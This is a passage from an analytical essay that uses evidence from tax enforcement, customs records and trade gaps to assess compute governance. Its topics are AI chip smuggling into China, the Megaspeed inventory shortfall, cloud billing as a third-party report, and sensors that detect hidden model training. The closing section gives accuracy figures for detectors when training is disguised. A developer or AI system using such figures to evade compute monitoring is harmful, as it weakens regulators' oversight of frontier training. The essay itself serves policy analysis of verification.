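| Since 1970, high | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

(The five-year and ten-year columns leave out episodes with too few years of data.)

Cagé and Gadenne conclude that cutting tariffs has had a higher fiscal cost for developing countries since 1970 than it had for today's rich countries at a similar stage. Their own breakdown makes this doubtful for the poorest group. Only seven early episodes began in countries that were then poor, and three of them recovered the lost revenue within ten years, a slightly lower rate than among poor countries since 1970. The early advantage comes from middle-income countries. The last column also favors the early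 episodes, because the records follow the early poor countries for about 50 years after tariffs began to fall and the recent ones for only about 20.

The comparison between rich and poor countries is firmer, and a second study supports it. Baunsgaard and Keen (2010), in *Tax revenue and (or?) trade liberalization*, examined whether domestic taxes had replaced lost trade taxes in 117 countries over 32 years. High-income countries had clearly replaced the lost revenue, and middle-income countries had done so essentially dollar for dollar in the long run. Low-income countries showed weaker signs of recovery, and their experiences varied widely.

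The two studies seem to disagree about the middle group, where Cagé and Gadenne find no recorded recovery in nearly a third of episodes. They may both be right, because if some countries raise much more than they lost, the average recovery can be close to a dollar for each dollar lost even though a third of countries never make up the difference. The count of failures is therefore a better guide than the average to what a particular government should expect.

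The lost revenue affected public services. In nearly 30 percent of the episodes in developing countries since 1970, government spending also never returned to its old level, although aid or borrowing seems to have replaced part of the revenue in some places.

Some of the countries that most clearly succeeded had a replacement for tariff revenue ready before they cut tariffs. Britain was a low-income country by modern standards in 1842, and over a third of its tax revenue came from duties on imports and exports. Robert Peel, the prime minister, cut tariffs widely and brought back the income tax, using a tax bureaucracy that dated from the Napoleonic Wars. The income tax raised more than he expected, and total revenue never fell. Chile introduced an income tax in 1924 and 1925 and began a long reduction in tariffs in 1927, and its total revenue did not fall either.

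Chile's later record is less clear. Its trade taxes fell again from 1975, when the government replaced many restrictions with a uniform 10 percent tariff, and total taxes had recovered by 1978. Trade taxes fell once more from 1985, and this time the records show no recovery in total taxes up to 2006. Chile is unlikely to have lost the ability to collect taxes in between, and the government may simply have wanted a smaller state. The developing countries that lost revenue after 1970 had started out collecting somewhat more than the others, 18.4 percent of GDP against 16.3 percent, which slightly supports that reading.

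Of the countries that lost revenue, 57 percent had an International Monetary Fund programme when the episode began, compared with 56 percent of the countries that didn't lose revenue. This counts against another popular explanation, that the IMF pushed countries to cut tariffs before they were ready. More democratic countries did slightly better, but the difference could be chance. *Tax revenue implications of trade liberalization in low-income countries* finds a stronger link in 35 low-income countries between 1975 and 2006, with significantly better recovery in those that were becoming democratic. Even these countries regained only about 45 cents in the long run for each dollar of trade tax they lost.

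### Does border revenue delay better administration?

A government that can fund itself from tariffs collected at its ports has little reason to train income tax inspectors. Compute governance carries the same risk, because a regulator that can count chips may never learn to check training runs.

The early United States fits the worry well. Davis reports that reforms in 1790 by Alexander Hamilton, the first Treasury secretary, allowed direct taxes to be cut by roughly 85 percent. The cut made political sense because state taxes had set off protests in the 1780s, and it probably made economic sense given the collection costs. But it also meant that the country did less of the harder kind of taxing. The customs service then grew for decades, and it mostly learned how to measure goods.

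But a state may rely on tariffs for a long time even if it could collect other taxes. After the War of 1812, Congress also used tariffs to protect American industry, and a government may keep a protective tariff however good its tax inspectors are. Davis argues with a formal model that more fiscal capacity can even lead to more protection, if the state has learned how to tax the people who lose from free trade. So American reliance on tariffs up to 1914 partly reflects who had influence in Congress.

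Losing easy tariff revenue has not always pushed governments to build better taxes, which suggests that easy revenue was not the main obstacle. In about a third of the episodes since 1970 in which developing countries lost tariff revenue, total tax revenue never recovered. Britain and Chile built a replacement tax before they cut tariffs. A government that loses tariff revenue needs inspectors to collect other taxes, but it has less money to train and pay them.

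Opening to trade may even help a tax office by moving production into large corporations, where capital is easier to tax. Bachas, Fisher-Post and colleagues (2023), in *Globalization and Factor Income Taxation*, found that effective tax rates on capital had risen in developing countries since the mid-1990s. Using the timing of trade reforms, they attribute a significant part of the rise to trade. VoxEU's *Trade liberalisation and taxation* reports that corporate income tax revenue fell after liberalisation, because competition cuts profits and multinationals can move theirs to tax havens. These findings needn't conflict, since an effective rate is the tax divided by the income, and the state could be taxing a larger share of smaller profits.

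The claim about delay is therefore supported by one good historical example but has not been cleanly tested. A government that relies on chip counts may well put off learning to inspect developers, but giving up the counts would not make it learn, and it would have less information in the meantime.

### Income that somebody else reports

It is easier to study how tax offices in rich countries observe incomes, because some of them have run experiments. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) analysed a Danish experiment on a representative sample of over 40,000 income tax filers (42,784 according to NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*). The tax office thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of the filers and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to a random selection from both halves. Some letters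 said an audit was certain, and others said there was a 50% chance of one.

The key distinction is between income that only the taxpayer reports and income covered by third-party reporting, such as wages and bank interest. The working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* puts evasion at 37 percent for the first kind and 0.3 percent for the second, which makes up 95 percent of all income. These figures imply overall evasion of about 2 percent:

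0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 37% ≈ 2.1%

Close to nine tenths of the evasion is in the 5 percent of income that nobody else reports.

The results from the letters are consistent with this. Self-reported income rose among people who received a letter and among people who had been audited the year before. Neither the letters nor the audits affected income that a third party had already reported, presumably because there was almost nothing left to correct.

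One weakness is that the experiment assigned audits and letters at random but not types of income. People who like to cheat may prefer to work for themselves, in which case some of the gap between 0.3 and 37 percent reflects who they are. However, Kleven and colleagues found that whether a person had self-reported income predicted evasion much better than characteristics such as age and sex. The 37 percent may also be too low, because auditors can't find cash that left no trace. Either way, Danes mostly pay because cheating on a salary doesn't work, and an unusual sense of civic duty would not explain why they cheat so much on other income.

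The Danish tax office learns about incomes mainly by comparing tax returns with lists from employers and banks, whereas a customs officer can observe a barrel directly. Employers have their own reasons to keep these lists honest. Wages reduce their taxable profit, and in a large firm too many people know the true figures for false books to stay secret. A street stall that pays a cousin in cash has neither reason. Cagé and Gadenne note that farm incomes are harder to observe than factory incomes and that small firms comply less than large ones. A poor country is short of both employers who can report on people and inspectors who can check them, and its government can fix only the shortage of inspectors by hiring.

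Trading partners can create a record of a firm's sales that tax authorities can check, as employers do for wages. Pomeranz tested this in Chile with two randomised experiments on more than 400,000 firms, published in 2015 as *No Taxation without Information*. A firm that buys from another firm wants a receipt because it needs one to reclaim the VAT it has paid. The sale then appears in the buyer's books, where an auditor can find it. A household can't reclaim VAT and may not care about a receipt, so this paper trail doesn't cover sales to households.

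The tax authority sent letters to a random group of firms warning them of closer scrutiny. The firms responded mainly by declaring more sales to final consumers, while their declared sales to other firms hardly changed. Pomeranz takes this as a sign that the paper trail had already deterred firms from hiding the sales it covered. Collusion might also explain the result, since a buyer and a seller who had agreed to keep a sale off both sets of books might ignore the letter. But the buyer would lose the refund, so the pair would gain little unless the buyer was also hiding its own sales.

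In the second experiment, the tax authority told some small firms it suspected of evasion that they would be audited. The firms' suppliers then paid more VAT, even though the authority had not contacted them, because an auditor who examines a firm's books can see what its suppliers sold to it. The firms' customers did not pay more.

On this evidence, AI development looks more like Danish wages, which employers report to the state, than like a market stall's income. Frontier developers are few, and most of them rent their chips from large companies that already meter use for billing. A state with few AI inspectors might monitor much of this development by collecting the billing records. But when Google DeepMind trains a model on Google's own chips, only Google can report the use, like a self-employed taxpayer reporting their own income.

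### When evasion moves to another line

Third-party reporting has a limit that the Danish and Chilean results do not show. A tax on profit depends on both sales and costs, and independent information is usually much easier to get on sales than on costs.

*Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) examines how firms in Ecuador responded when the tax authority questioned their reported revenue. The authority compared the revenue on firms' past returns with figures from other sources, then wrote to firms with large gaps and asked them to correct their returns. The study is a natural experiment because the authority acted for its own purposes and the researchers estimated the effect afterwards.

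Firms that amended their returns raised their reported revenue, and when the letter named a figure, they tended to match it. They also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue. Ecuador taxed profits at about 25 percent, so each extra dollar of revenue produced about 1 cent of tax instead of the 25 cents it would have produced if reported costs had not changed.

Some of these extra costs may be real, since a firm that hid a sale may also have left out the cost of the goods, and an honest correction would change both. But it is unlikely that so many firms had been hiding sales on which they made a profit of only 4 percent. More likely, firms stopped understating their revenue, which the tax office could check, and overstated their costs instead, which it couldn't. The programme would have looked like a great success from the revenue figures alone.

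Pakistan's turnover tax ignores costs, so companies can't reduce it by overstating them. In a 2015 study, Best and colleagues presented a theory that favours such a tax when enforcement is weak, and also measured how much difference it makes. A Pakistani company owed either 35 percent of its profit or 0.5 percent of its sales, whichever was larger. The two amounts are equal when reported profit is 1.43 percent of sales.

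A company with sales of 1,000 and a true profit of 100 owes 35 in tax if it reports honestly. By inventing costs of about 86, it can cut its reported profit to 14.3 and its tax to 5. Inventing more costs would not lower its bill further, because the turnover tax is also 5 and does not depend on costs. If many companies invent costs, an unusually large number should report profits of about 1.43 percent of sales.

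The tax returns do show a large cluster of companies at that ratio, and the cluster disappeared in a year when Pakistan had suspended the turnover tax. Real business decisions are unlikely to have caused it, because such a small tax on sales hardly affects production. Best and colleagues estimated from the size of the cluster that the turnover tax reduces evasion by up to 60 to 70 percent of corporate income.

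The estimate applies only to companies near the threshold, and the remedy works only while hiding sales is harder than inventing costs. That is probably true when the buyer is another firm that wants a receipt. But when households pay cash, a heavier tax on turnover would give shopkeepers a reason to stop recording sales.

Regulators of compute would face the same choice. Suppose a cloud provider reports that a customer used enough chip time for a training run of 10^26 operations. The customer can answer that most of it went on serving users and the rest on hundreds of small experiments. Those claims work like deductions, and if developers behave like Ecuadorian firms, they will raise their claims to match whatever the provider reports. A regulator could ignore the claims and apply its rule to total use, as Pakistan did with sales. It would have much less to verify, but the rule would also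 cover companies that run a popular chatbot and have never trained a large model.

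## Customs records: how much trade escapes the border

A customs office that doubts an import declaration can check it with customs in the exporting country, much as a tax office can check a wage slip with the employer. Most goods that cross a border are recorded twice in official figures, as an export by one government and as an import by another. A trader who lies to one government often has no reason to tell the same lie to the other. If one country reports exporting $100 million of a product to its neighbour and the neighbour reports importing $70 million, the $30 million difference should be investigated.

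Import and export records don't match even when both are honest. Importing countries usually include freight and insurance in the value of goods, while exporting countries usually don't. Goods that leave in December may arrive in January and be counted in different years. The two customs offices may file the same machine under different headings, or disagree about where it came from if it passed through a third port. A gap between the records is therefore weak evidence of evasion unless it shows a pattern that honest errors wouldn't produce.

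### Missing imports in China

Fisman and Wei (2004), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, found such a pattern in Hong Kong's exports to mainland China. For each of 1,663 products in 1998, they calculated

gap = log(exports reported by Hong Kong) − log(imports reported by China)

and compared it with the tax that China charged on the product at the border. This tax, a tariff plus VAT, averaged 36 percent. For each extra percentage point of tax, the gap grew by about 3 percent.

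The average gap was slightly negative, meaning that China tended to record more than Hong Kong did. Fisman and Wei think Chinese officials were counting some goods that had only passed through Hong Kong as if they came from there. This transit trade was more than five times as large as Hong Kong's own exports to China. But transit goods are taxed the same as other imports, so there is no reason for the error to be worse for highly taxed products. The error therefore makes the average gap a poor measure of evasion, but it doesn't affect the relationship between the gap and the tax rate.

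Another check supports evasion as the explanation. China exempted many imports from tariffs, and for products that were fully exempt, a higher official rate had no detectable effect on the gap. If highly taxed goods were just harder to record, the exemptions shouldn't have mattered. Still, the tax rate explains only about 2 percent of the variation in the gap across products, so an inspector can't use this method to identify which gaps came from cheating, even though it can detect evasion across a thousand products.

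Much of the evasion came from mislabelling goods. When Fisman and Wei controlled for the tax on similar products, the estimated effect of a product's own tax on the gap roughly doubled, and the gap was smaller where similar products were also heavily taxed. Relabelling would produce this pattern, because declaring a chair as a chair part saves money only if parts are taxed less. In 1996, the highest and lowest tax rates within narrow groups of furniture differed by 20 percentage points on average, and the gap was 64 percent higher for goods taxed at the top rate. After China made its furniture rates uniform in 1997, that 64 percent difference shrank to about 3 percent.

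By contrast, the physical quantity that went missing had no clear relationship with the tax before any adjustment for relabelling. Apparently the goods mostly went through customs, where officials counted them under the wrong heading. The American customs service of the 1840s was also better at measuring goods than at judging them, and a chip rule depends heavily on judging them.

Evasion hardly seemed to depend on the tax rate below about 34 percent, but it rose steeply above that. Fisman and Wei suggest that cheating has a fixed cost, so importers don't evade until the tax saved is large enough. At the average rate of 36 percent, raising the tax by one percentage point would increase the duty on each declared dollar by about 2.8 percent but reduce the declared value by about 3 percent, so revenue would fall slightly.

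When chip sales are banned, the black-market price premium is roughly equivalent to a tax rate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) suggests that smuggled chips may sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. The reward for smuggling would then be similar to the reward for evading a tax of 50 to 100 percent, which is well into the range where Chinese importers cheated. Few products in the 1998 data had rates that high, so this comparison is an extrapolation.

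### Servers that only one side recorded

In September 2026, Juniewicz made the same kind of comparison for Epoch AI in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

Here the importer's figure is larger than the exporter's, the opposite of the gap that tariff evasion produces, because the smugglers are trying to evade an export rule. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but China doesn't ban their sale there. A Chinese buyer therefore has little reason to hide a server from Chinese customs, while the shipper has good reason to keep it out of Malaysia's records.

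"Consistent with" is as strong as the claim can be, because several other things could produce such a gap. China may list a server under Malaysia because a factory there assembled it, while Malaysia lists the same server as an export to Singapore or Hong Kong because it goes there next. Goods that stop in a free-trade zone may never enter Malaysia's export figures. One country may classify a product as a server while the other classifies it as computer parts. Many servers also contain no restricted chips. Freight and insurance can't explain a sixfold difference, but transit trade might explain much of it.

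The $3.2 billion is also only the size of a gap, and the average gap in Hong Kong was in the wrong direction. It would be more useful to know whether ordinary computers, which no export rule covers, show a similar gap between Malaysia and China, or whether the server gap opened when the United States tightened its controls in October 2023.

Some other records make smuggling more plausible. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reports that Taiwan recorded $1.87 billion of computer exports to Malaysia in March 2025 alone, up from $402 million a year earlier. Malaysia was therefore receiving more than enough hardware to supply the missing exports, though much of it may have stayed there, since the country has been building data centres and buyers were hurrying to beat a new American rule. In one case, a server that its manufacturer had shipped to Malaysia was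 found in Shanghai, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai* (2026).

Malaysian customs has caught some shipments. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) describes a seizure of 72 server units in June (the price is in Singapore dollars), and Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes another in October. Both times the servers had been misclassified again, this time as components. Together the seizures were worth about 25 million US dollars, less than 1 percent of the gap, though they happened after the period the gap covers.

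### Estimating what nobody recorded

Trade gaps can be calculated only for pairs of countries with usable records. Epoch AI's April report estimated the total with two other methods, which should agree because every smuggled chip has to leave legitimate trade somewhere and reach a buyer in China.

The diversion method starts from indictments and press investigations. The listed cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up almost 90% of that computing power. One concerns employees of the server maker Supermicro, whom US prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, and the other the cloud provider Megaspeed. Courts have yet to test most of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China, so the model discounts them. It then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling.

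To scale its estimate, Epoch AI assumes that journalists and prosecutors detect about 25 percent of diverted chips, with a range of 10 to 80 percent (a note gives the upper bound as 60). It based this partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which it uses detection rates of 25 and 33 percent. It expects chip smuggling to be easier to detect than some other kinds of illicit trade, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

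The median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents. At a detection rate of 25 percent, that implies roughly 130,000 of the alleged 282,000 were real. With the same 130,000, a detection rate of 10 percent would give a total of 1.3 million, and a rate of 80 percent would give about 160,000. The model's range for this method is 180,000 to 1.6 million, so most of the uncertainty could come from the detection rate, which nobody has measured. That rate was based partly on taxes, so the estimate can't be used as evidence that chips leak about as much as taxes do. Denmark's tax office measured what it was missing by auditing people at random, but no agency seems to have done that with chip buyers.

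The resale method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters in 2024 found between 70 and 100 dealers, and the model uses a range of 38 to 150 for that year. Most of these dealers are assumed to sell between 200 and 12,000 chips, and about 82 percent of smuggled chips are assumed to go through dealers. This gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

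Epoch AI's combined estimate is 660,000 through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That interval is narrower than the one from either method alone, which is justified only if the two methods' errors are unrelated. Both methods rely partly on the same journalism, and a few cases appear in both lists, so the interval should probably be somewhat wider.

Two earlier estimates are lower. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS, 2025) put the figure for 2024 at around 140,000 chips, and Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that estimate to 2025. The table uses Epoch AI's comparison of the three estimates, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

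| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | uses the CNAS figure | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | none | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| Chips, both years | none | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) |
| H100-equivalents, both years | none | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

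The agreement between these estimates is weak evidence because they share data. ChinaTalk's figure starts from the CNAS one, and Epoch AI's resale method takes its 2024 dealer numbers and most of its sales volumes from CNAS. The estimates disagree most about which chips people smuggled. Epoch AI's total is 23 percent higher than ChinaTalk's in chips and 47 percent higher in computing power, mainly because it assumes more of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. A customs officer who counted every chip correctly but couldn't tell the generations apart would miss that difference.

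A few cruder figures are useful mainly as proof that restricted chips show up even in open records. CNAS found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though it calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. The research organisation C4ADS (2026) counted only chips that documents name explicitly. It found 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025, plus 56 chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought in about six months, and it says these figures almost certainly understate the total.

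At the high end, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That is equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s at 1.25 kilowatts per chip, the rate implied by Sastry and colleagues' figure for a cluster. This estimate is nearly double Epoch AI's median but within Epoch's range, and it comes almost a year later.

### Is that a lot?

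Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provide about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power. A customs service would probably be pleased with so small a loss, since few poor countries lose as little as 3 percent of their tariff revenue. But the controls exist to limit China, and the same chips provide about a third of China's computing power. At the top of Epoch AI's range, smuggling would have supplied most of it.

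The estimates also complicate the claim that the flow of chips is easier to observe than their use. Legal flows are easy to observe. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Smuggled flows are harder to estimate. The top of the range for them is more than five times the bottom, while the top of Epoch AI's range for the computing power available to OpenAI at the end of 2025 was less than twice the bottom. Outsiders can therefore estimate one cooperative American developer's computing power more precisely than the flow of smuggled chips.

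That comparison is a little unfair to border records, because OpenAI isn't trying to hide its data centres. Hidden training runs might be even harder to count than smuggled chips. Still, the comparison suggests that the advantage of border records depends heavily on whether anyone wants to falsify them, and a strict rule gives people a reason to. When the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, the Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of chips were smuggled in about three months, according to Epoch AI.

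CNAS estimates that smugglers probably made about $140 million from just three reported cases, more than twice the annual budget of about $55 million for enforcing all American export controls.

### What an inventory adds

Comparing two customs records can't show what happens to a chip after it has been properly imported. Someone has to visit the building and count the chips to find that out, as Nvidia did for one very large buyer.

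Alice Huang founded Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud provider, in 2023. It became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Bloomberg reported that by November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 of Nvidia's AI chips, known as graphics processing units (GPUs), for at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. About 50,000, or 37 percent of the imports, were missing from that catalogue. Epoch AI estimates that these would amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, because most seem to be Blackwells.

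The shortfall doesn't prove anything went to China. Chips can be in a warehouse, in transit or at a site the inspectors didn't visit, and the two counts may not refer to the same date. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that some of the equipment was still in boxes. The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026) reports his testimony that Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025, after meeting resistance to its attempt to examine some units. American investigators had asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records the month before, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026).

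Megaspeed gives a different account in CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026), saying that it takes export control laws seriously and has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China.

Governments have become more suspicious since. Malaysia's trade ministry is working with customs to find out whether Megaspeed or its Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, re-exported any chips. AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026) quotes the ministry as saying it had never cleared either company. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reports that the data centre operator DayOne cut ties with Speedmatrix after the United States put it on a trade blacklist. Bloomberg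 has also reported that two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. Those chips may not have come from Megaspeed's stock. The census may settle some of these questions if the law firm publishes it.

Whatever the census finds, the case shows that a physical count can add a lot to import figures, which did not reveal a shortfall on their own. Counting servers is also fairly unintrusive, since inspectors don't need to know what is running on them.

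But Nvidia did the counting, and unlike an employer reporting wages, it had little to gain from an honest count, which might show that a customer worth billions of dollars couldn't account for its chips. It also had no right to force entry, and its main penalty was to stop selling, which doesn't recover hardware already delivered. A tax office would not normally leave an audit to the company that profits from the sale. Location verification, which checks remotely that a chip is still where it should be, would reduce the need for visits, but someone would still have to follow up when a chip failed the check.

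### Scattered or pooled

The threshold calculations suggested that, for frontier training, the total number of chips matters less than how many a single developer can use together. The available evidence is mixed.

Most reported sales are small. One dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order of 2,000. A buyer with 300 H100s would need about 26 years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, and a buyer with 2,400, the size of one broker's order, would need more than three years. If all 660,000 H100-equivalents were spread among buyers this small, they could serve many users and run many experiments, but no owner could train a frontier model with its own chips.

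A few very large cases, however, account for most of the reported chips, with Supermicro and Megaspeed making up about 83 percent of the alleged total. If a single developer had received all the chips in the Supermicro case, it could complete the same run in about three weeks. In a smaller case, Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. If each server held the usual eight chips, and all were H100s, the run would take about 13 months.

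Neither pattern establishes who ended up with the chips, which is what matters for training. Customs data and indictments mostly identify sellers and middlemen. Large cases also attract prosecutors and reporters, so they are probably overrepresented in the known total. A large consignment may be split among many buyers, and prosecutors say the Supermicro servers went through a network of brokers. One developer may also buy from fifty dealers or rent from fifty owners, although connecting chips in many buildings for one training run is harder than using a single cluster.

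How many smuggled chips a developer would have to pool to be dangerous depends on the goal. A run of 10^26 operations in 100 days needs only about 4 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled into China. Matching the largest American clusters needs far more. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) compares more than 450,000 smuggled chips to one or two leading AI supercomputers of early 2026, so a developer would have to gather at least half of them to equal one. OpenAI alone had access to more than twice the computing power in Epoch AI's median estimate. Smuggled chips alone look too few to let China catch up, but easily enough for a developer there to break a rule against training models above a fixed size.

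Some evidence comes from the AI models themselves. Of the 22 notable models CNAS counted that were built exclusively in China by 2025 and whose hardware was public, only two had used Chinese chips. The rest used foreign chips, but many of those were legal exports. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found signs of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. Those chips could have been smuggled into China and pooled there. The developers could also have rented them in another country, which American rules generally allowed in the spring of 2026, and customs offices would then have had nothing to record.

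## Engineering studies: what can be observed about the use of chips

A developer that rents chips abroad leaves nothing for customs to record, but it does get a bill. The case for chokepoint controls rests partly on the belief that use is much harder to check than shipments. How far that is true depends on what a government wants to know:

1. How many chip-hours did the customer use? (A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour.)
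2. Were the chips training a model or running a finished one?
3. How many operations did the training run take?
4. Did the model, or the data it learned from, comply with a rule?

Billing records already show how many chip-hours a customer has used. A verifier needs readings from the hardware to recognise training, and more information about the work to measure a training run. To check compliance with a rule about models or data, a person or a program has to examine the developer's code and files.

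Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early proposal, started at the hard end of this list. In Ansari's summary in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), chips would save snapshots of a model during training and send the verifier a hash of each one, a short fingerprint that changes if the snapshot does. Inspectors would later analyse the logs from a sample of chips. Shavit left secure and efficient methods for that analysis to future work. Another early proposal, *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, started at the other end, with the companies that already know something about use. It argued that cloud providers should secure AI systems, keep records for policymakers, verify what customers do and act against those who break the rules. It also warned that this would be hard to reconcile with customers' privacy.

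### The cloud provider's bill

In April 2026 Ansari sorted 20 proposed hardware mechanisms by how close they are to being usable, based on published work and without testing any of them. Billing records are in the group that governments could use now. The run of 10^26 operations from the earlier examples takes about 70 million H100-hours. At two dollars an hour, the provider would bill $140 million for it.

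Such a bill is a good third-party report because the provider and the customer have opposing interests. A provider that understated a customer's use would lose revenue or have to falsify its accounts, and the customer would dispute an overstatement. Danish wage reports and Chilean receipts are reliable for much the same reason. But a provider has no commercial reason to record what it doesn't charge for. It may not know whether its chips trained a model or answered users' questions, just as a bank knows the size of a payment but often not what it was for.

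Employers report wages and also withhold the tax on them. Similarly, a cloud provider can suspend a customer's account, which Ansari says is already common practice. But a provider may not want to police its largest customers, and Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic, which rents chips from both.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Egan and Heim, borrows from the rules that require banks to identify their customers. Under their monitoring plan, as Ansari describes it, providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at code or data.

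This gets harder when a customer has several providers, as OpenAI does. If three providers each supply 25 million chip-hours, none has supplied enough for the run, but together they have. A tax office solves the same problem with a taxpayer number, which lets it add up wages from different employers. An AI regulator would need a common customer number, information on who owns each customer, and reports from every provider. Ansari considers identity checks straightforward for a single provider and sees coordination between providers as the main difficulty.

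When Google DeepMind uses Google's own chips, no outside company bills it for them. Egan and Heim suggest that large companies should also keep records of their own use, but those records would be self-reported. The electricity supplier is still an outside source of evidence. A site whose chips draw 25 megawatts for 100 days could have run about 20,000 H100s in that time, or 48 million chip-hours. This sets only a loose upper limit on Google DeepMind's use, because it may share those sites with Google's other users.

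Employees who know that the records are false could also report this. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, counts whistleblowers among the most useful sources on secret projects and proposes strong incentives for them, modelled on an American programme for reporting securities fraud. That programme offers whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. A government could set up a similar programme without new chip technology.

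### Training or inference?

Training and inference use a chip differently. In each step of training, the chip runs the model on some data, works backwards to find how each of the model's numbers should change, and then updates them. Inference only runs the model. The update depends more on memory than on arithmetic, so the chip's power draw dips recognisably during it. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, and the whole site's power draw rises and falls with them.

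In April, Ansari could cite a classifier that was 95 percent accurate in cooperative settings, but no systematic test against people who disguise their work. Four studies have since supplied some evidence. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used the sensors built into the chips. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe clamped around the power cables of one chip and a classifier trained on labelled examples. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a similar probe but recorded only the permitted work and flagged whatever looked different. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a power meter for an entire data centre. The table lists the methods in that order.

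| Source of the reading | Data | Headline result | Hardest disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip's own sensors | 1,404 runs on nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% accuracy |
| Probe, with examples of training | 1,610 five-second recordings, one H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected; at least 98% with an added rule |
| Probe, with permitted work only | 23.4 hours, one H200 | at least 99.9% detected | at least 99.9% detected |
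| Meter for the whole site | simulated | at least 96% detected in five minutes | 27% detected in five minutes; 87% within a day |

Each study used its own data and its own disguises, so the rows can't be read as a ranking. Kimpson's near-perfect result, for example, comes from a very small model on a single chip, and Kimpson did not test the detector against an operator who adapts to it.

The chip's own sensors are cheap to read and need no new equipment, but someone has to vouch for the readings. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish customers who rent chips from companies that own them. A customer doesn't control the provider's machines, so the provider can report the readings, much as an employer reports wages. An owner could change the readings before anyone else saw them, and the protected hardware that would prevent this still has to be built. An inspector's own probe avoids this problem,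 but Gargiulo and Kulp say it requires physical access and probably a continuous presence on site.

Even an accurate classifier can produce many false alarms when few jobs are training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other work. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 monitored jobs are training. The classifier would flag about 99 of those and about 303 of the other 9,900, so about three out of four alarms would be false. A regulator can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence, but it will then miss more training.

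Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip. At that rate, a cluster of 20,000 chips would produce almost 2,300 false alarms an hour. One alarm is far too few to estimate a rate, and an inspector could combine readings from many chips, but nobody has yet shown how well that works. The method also depends on a good recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor raised an alarm during nearly all idle time, which an inspector would notice. But if the operator corrupted the recording, the monitor could fail to raise an alarm during training, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely.

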